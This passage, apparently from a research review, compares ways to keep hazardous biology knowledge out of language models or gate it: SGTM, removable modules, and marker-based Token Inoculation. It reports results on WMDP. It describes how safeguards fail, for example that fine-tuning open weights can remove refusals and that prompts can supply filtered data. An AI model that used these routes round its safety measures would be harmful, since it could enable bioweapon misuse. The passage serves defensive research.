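SGTM can also train on text that nobody has labelled as hazardous or safe, which is useful for channels where the filter's recall is unknown. A developer could leave all scientific text from such a channel unlabelled and hope that the reserved parameters absorb whatever is hazardous in it, instead of deleting the channel or assuming it is clean. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM needed about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

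### Keeping the knowledge and controlling access

A third group of researchers would leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would have to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a model with a removable module for each restricted subject, so one training run with four such subjects gives 16 possible versions. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model, and the tests measured only how well the models predict text, not what they can do for a user.

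Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, go further and teach the model the hazardous answers on purpose. The researchers, at the South Korean company Naver, argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the material it should refuse to share. Their method, Token Inoculation, continues an existing model's pretraining on the hazard-related papers from WMDP. They use a scoring rule to select the most hazardous sentences, about 40% of the collection, and put a special marker in front of each one.

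They then fine-tune the model to refuse hazardous questions when the marker is absent, and to answer the same questions when the marker is placed just before the answer. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker when serving users, so the model should refuse. In the researchers' tests, users gained nothing by typing the marker themselves, and the refusal rate on WMDP's biology questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

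On the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it mostly refused to answer. The model kept 93% of its score on general questions. The researchers also removed the answer options, had the models write their own answers, and used other language models to judge them.

| Method | WMDP-Bio: correct | WMDP-Bio: refused | WMDP-Bio: answers with actionable detail | Ordinary virology: correct | Ordinary virology: refused |
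|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning (the WMDP method) | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

Token Inoculation preserved more ordinary virology knowledge than the other methods, but the model still refused almost a third of questions on the subject. Some of the unlearned model's wrong answers still contained actionable detail, which scoring only correctness would miss.

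To test their central claim, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs, which moderately supports the claim. The researchers compared their method with unlearning and refusal training but not with a model pretrained on filtered data, so the results can't show that filtering would have done worse.

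The method assumes that users never get the model's weights, and Lee, Han and Yun exclude attackers who have them from their threat model. A model that has been taught the answers is close to the worst starting point for an open-weight release, because fine-tuning can remove its refusals. The removable modules suit open release better, because the developer can delete them before publishing the weights. Developers can also release filtered models openly, but O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough, because attackers can fine-tune a model on relevant data or supply that data in a prompt. He doubts that even aggressive filtering will remain effective as models improve.

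### Whether any filter can be precise enough

The most basic doubt is whether hazardous knowledge can be separated from ordinary science at all. Anthropic calls this an open problem for both filtering and removable modules, since some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly. Lee, Han and Yun measured the overlap in the Qwen model's internal representations and found that 43% of ordinary virology exam questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP biology questions.

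That figure comes from a two-dimensional projection of one model's activations, and it concerns short questions, which are harder to tell apart than whole papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models lost most of their measured hazardous knowledge and kept their general scores. But broad tests like MMLU barely cover advanced virology, so those scores show little about how much legitimate knowledge of it the models lost.

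Most of these approaches need labels, including the ones designed to replace filtering. SGTM and the removable modules use labels to decide which parameters learn from a document, and Token Inoculation uses them to place its markers. If the labeller works only in English, it will miss a Korean protocol, as a filter would, and the general-purpose parameters will learn from it or it will go unmarked. The methods differ in how much harm that does. To settle the dispute, a researcher could train a model on Wikipedia in English and Korean, label biology articles only in English, and compare SGTM with plain filtering. If the reserved parameters absorbed most of the Korean biology, tolerant training would be a workable way to handle channels that no filter covers. If they absorbed little, developers would still need a good classifier for every channel that matters.
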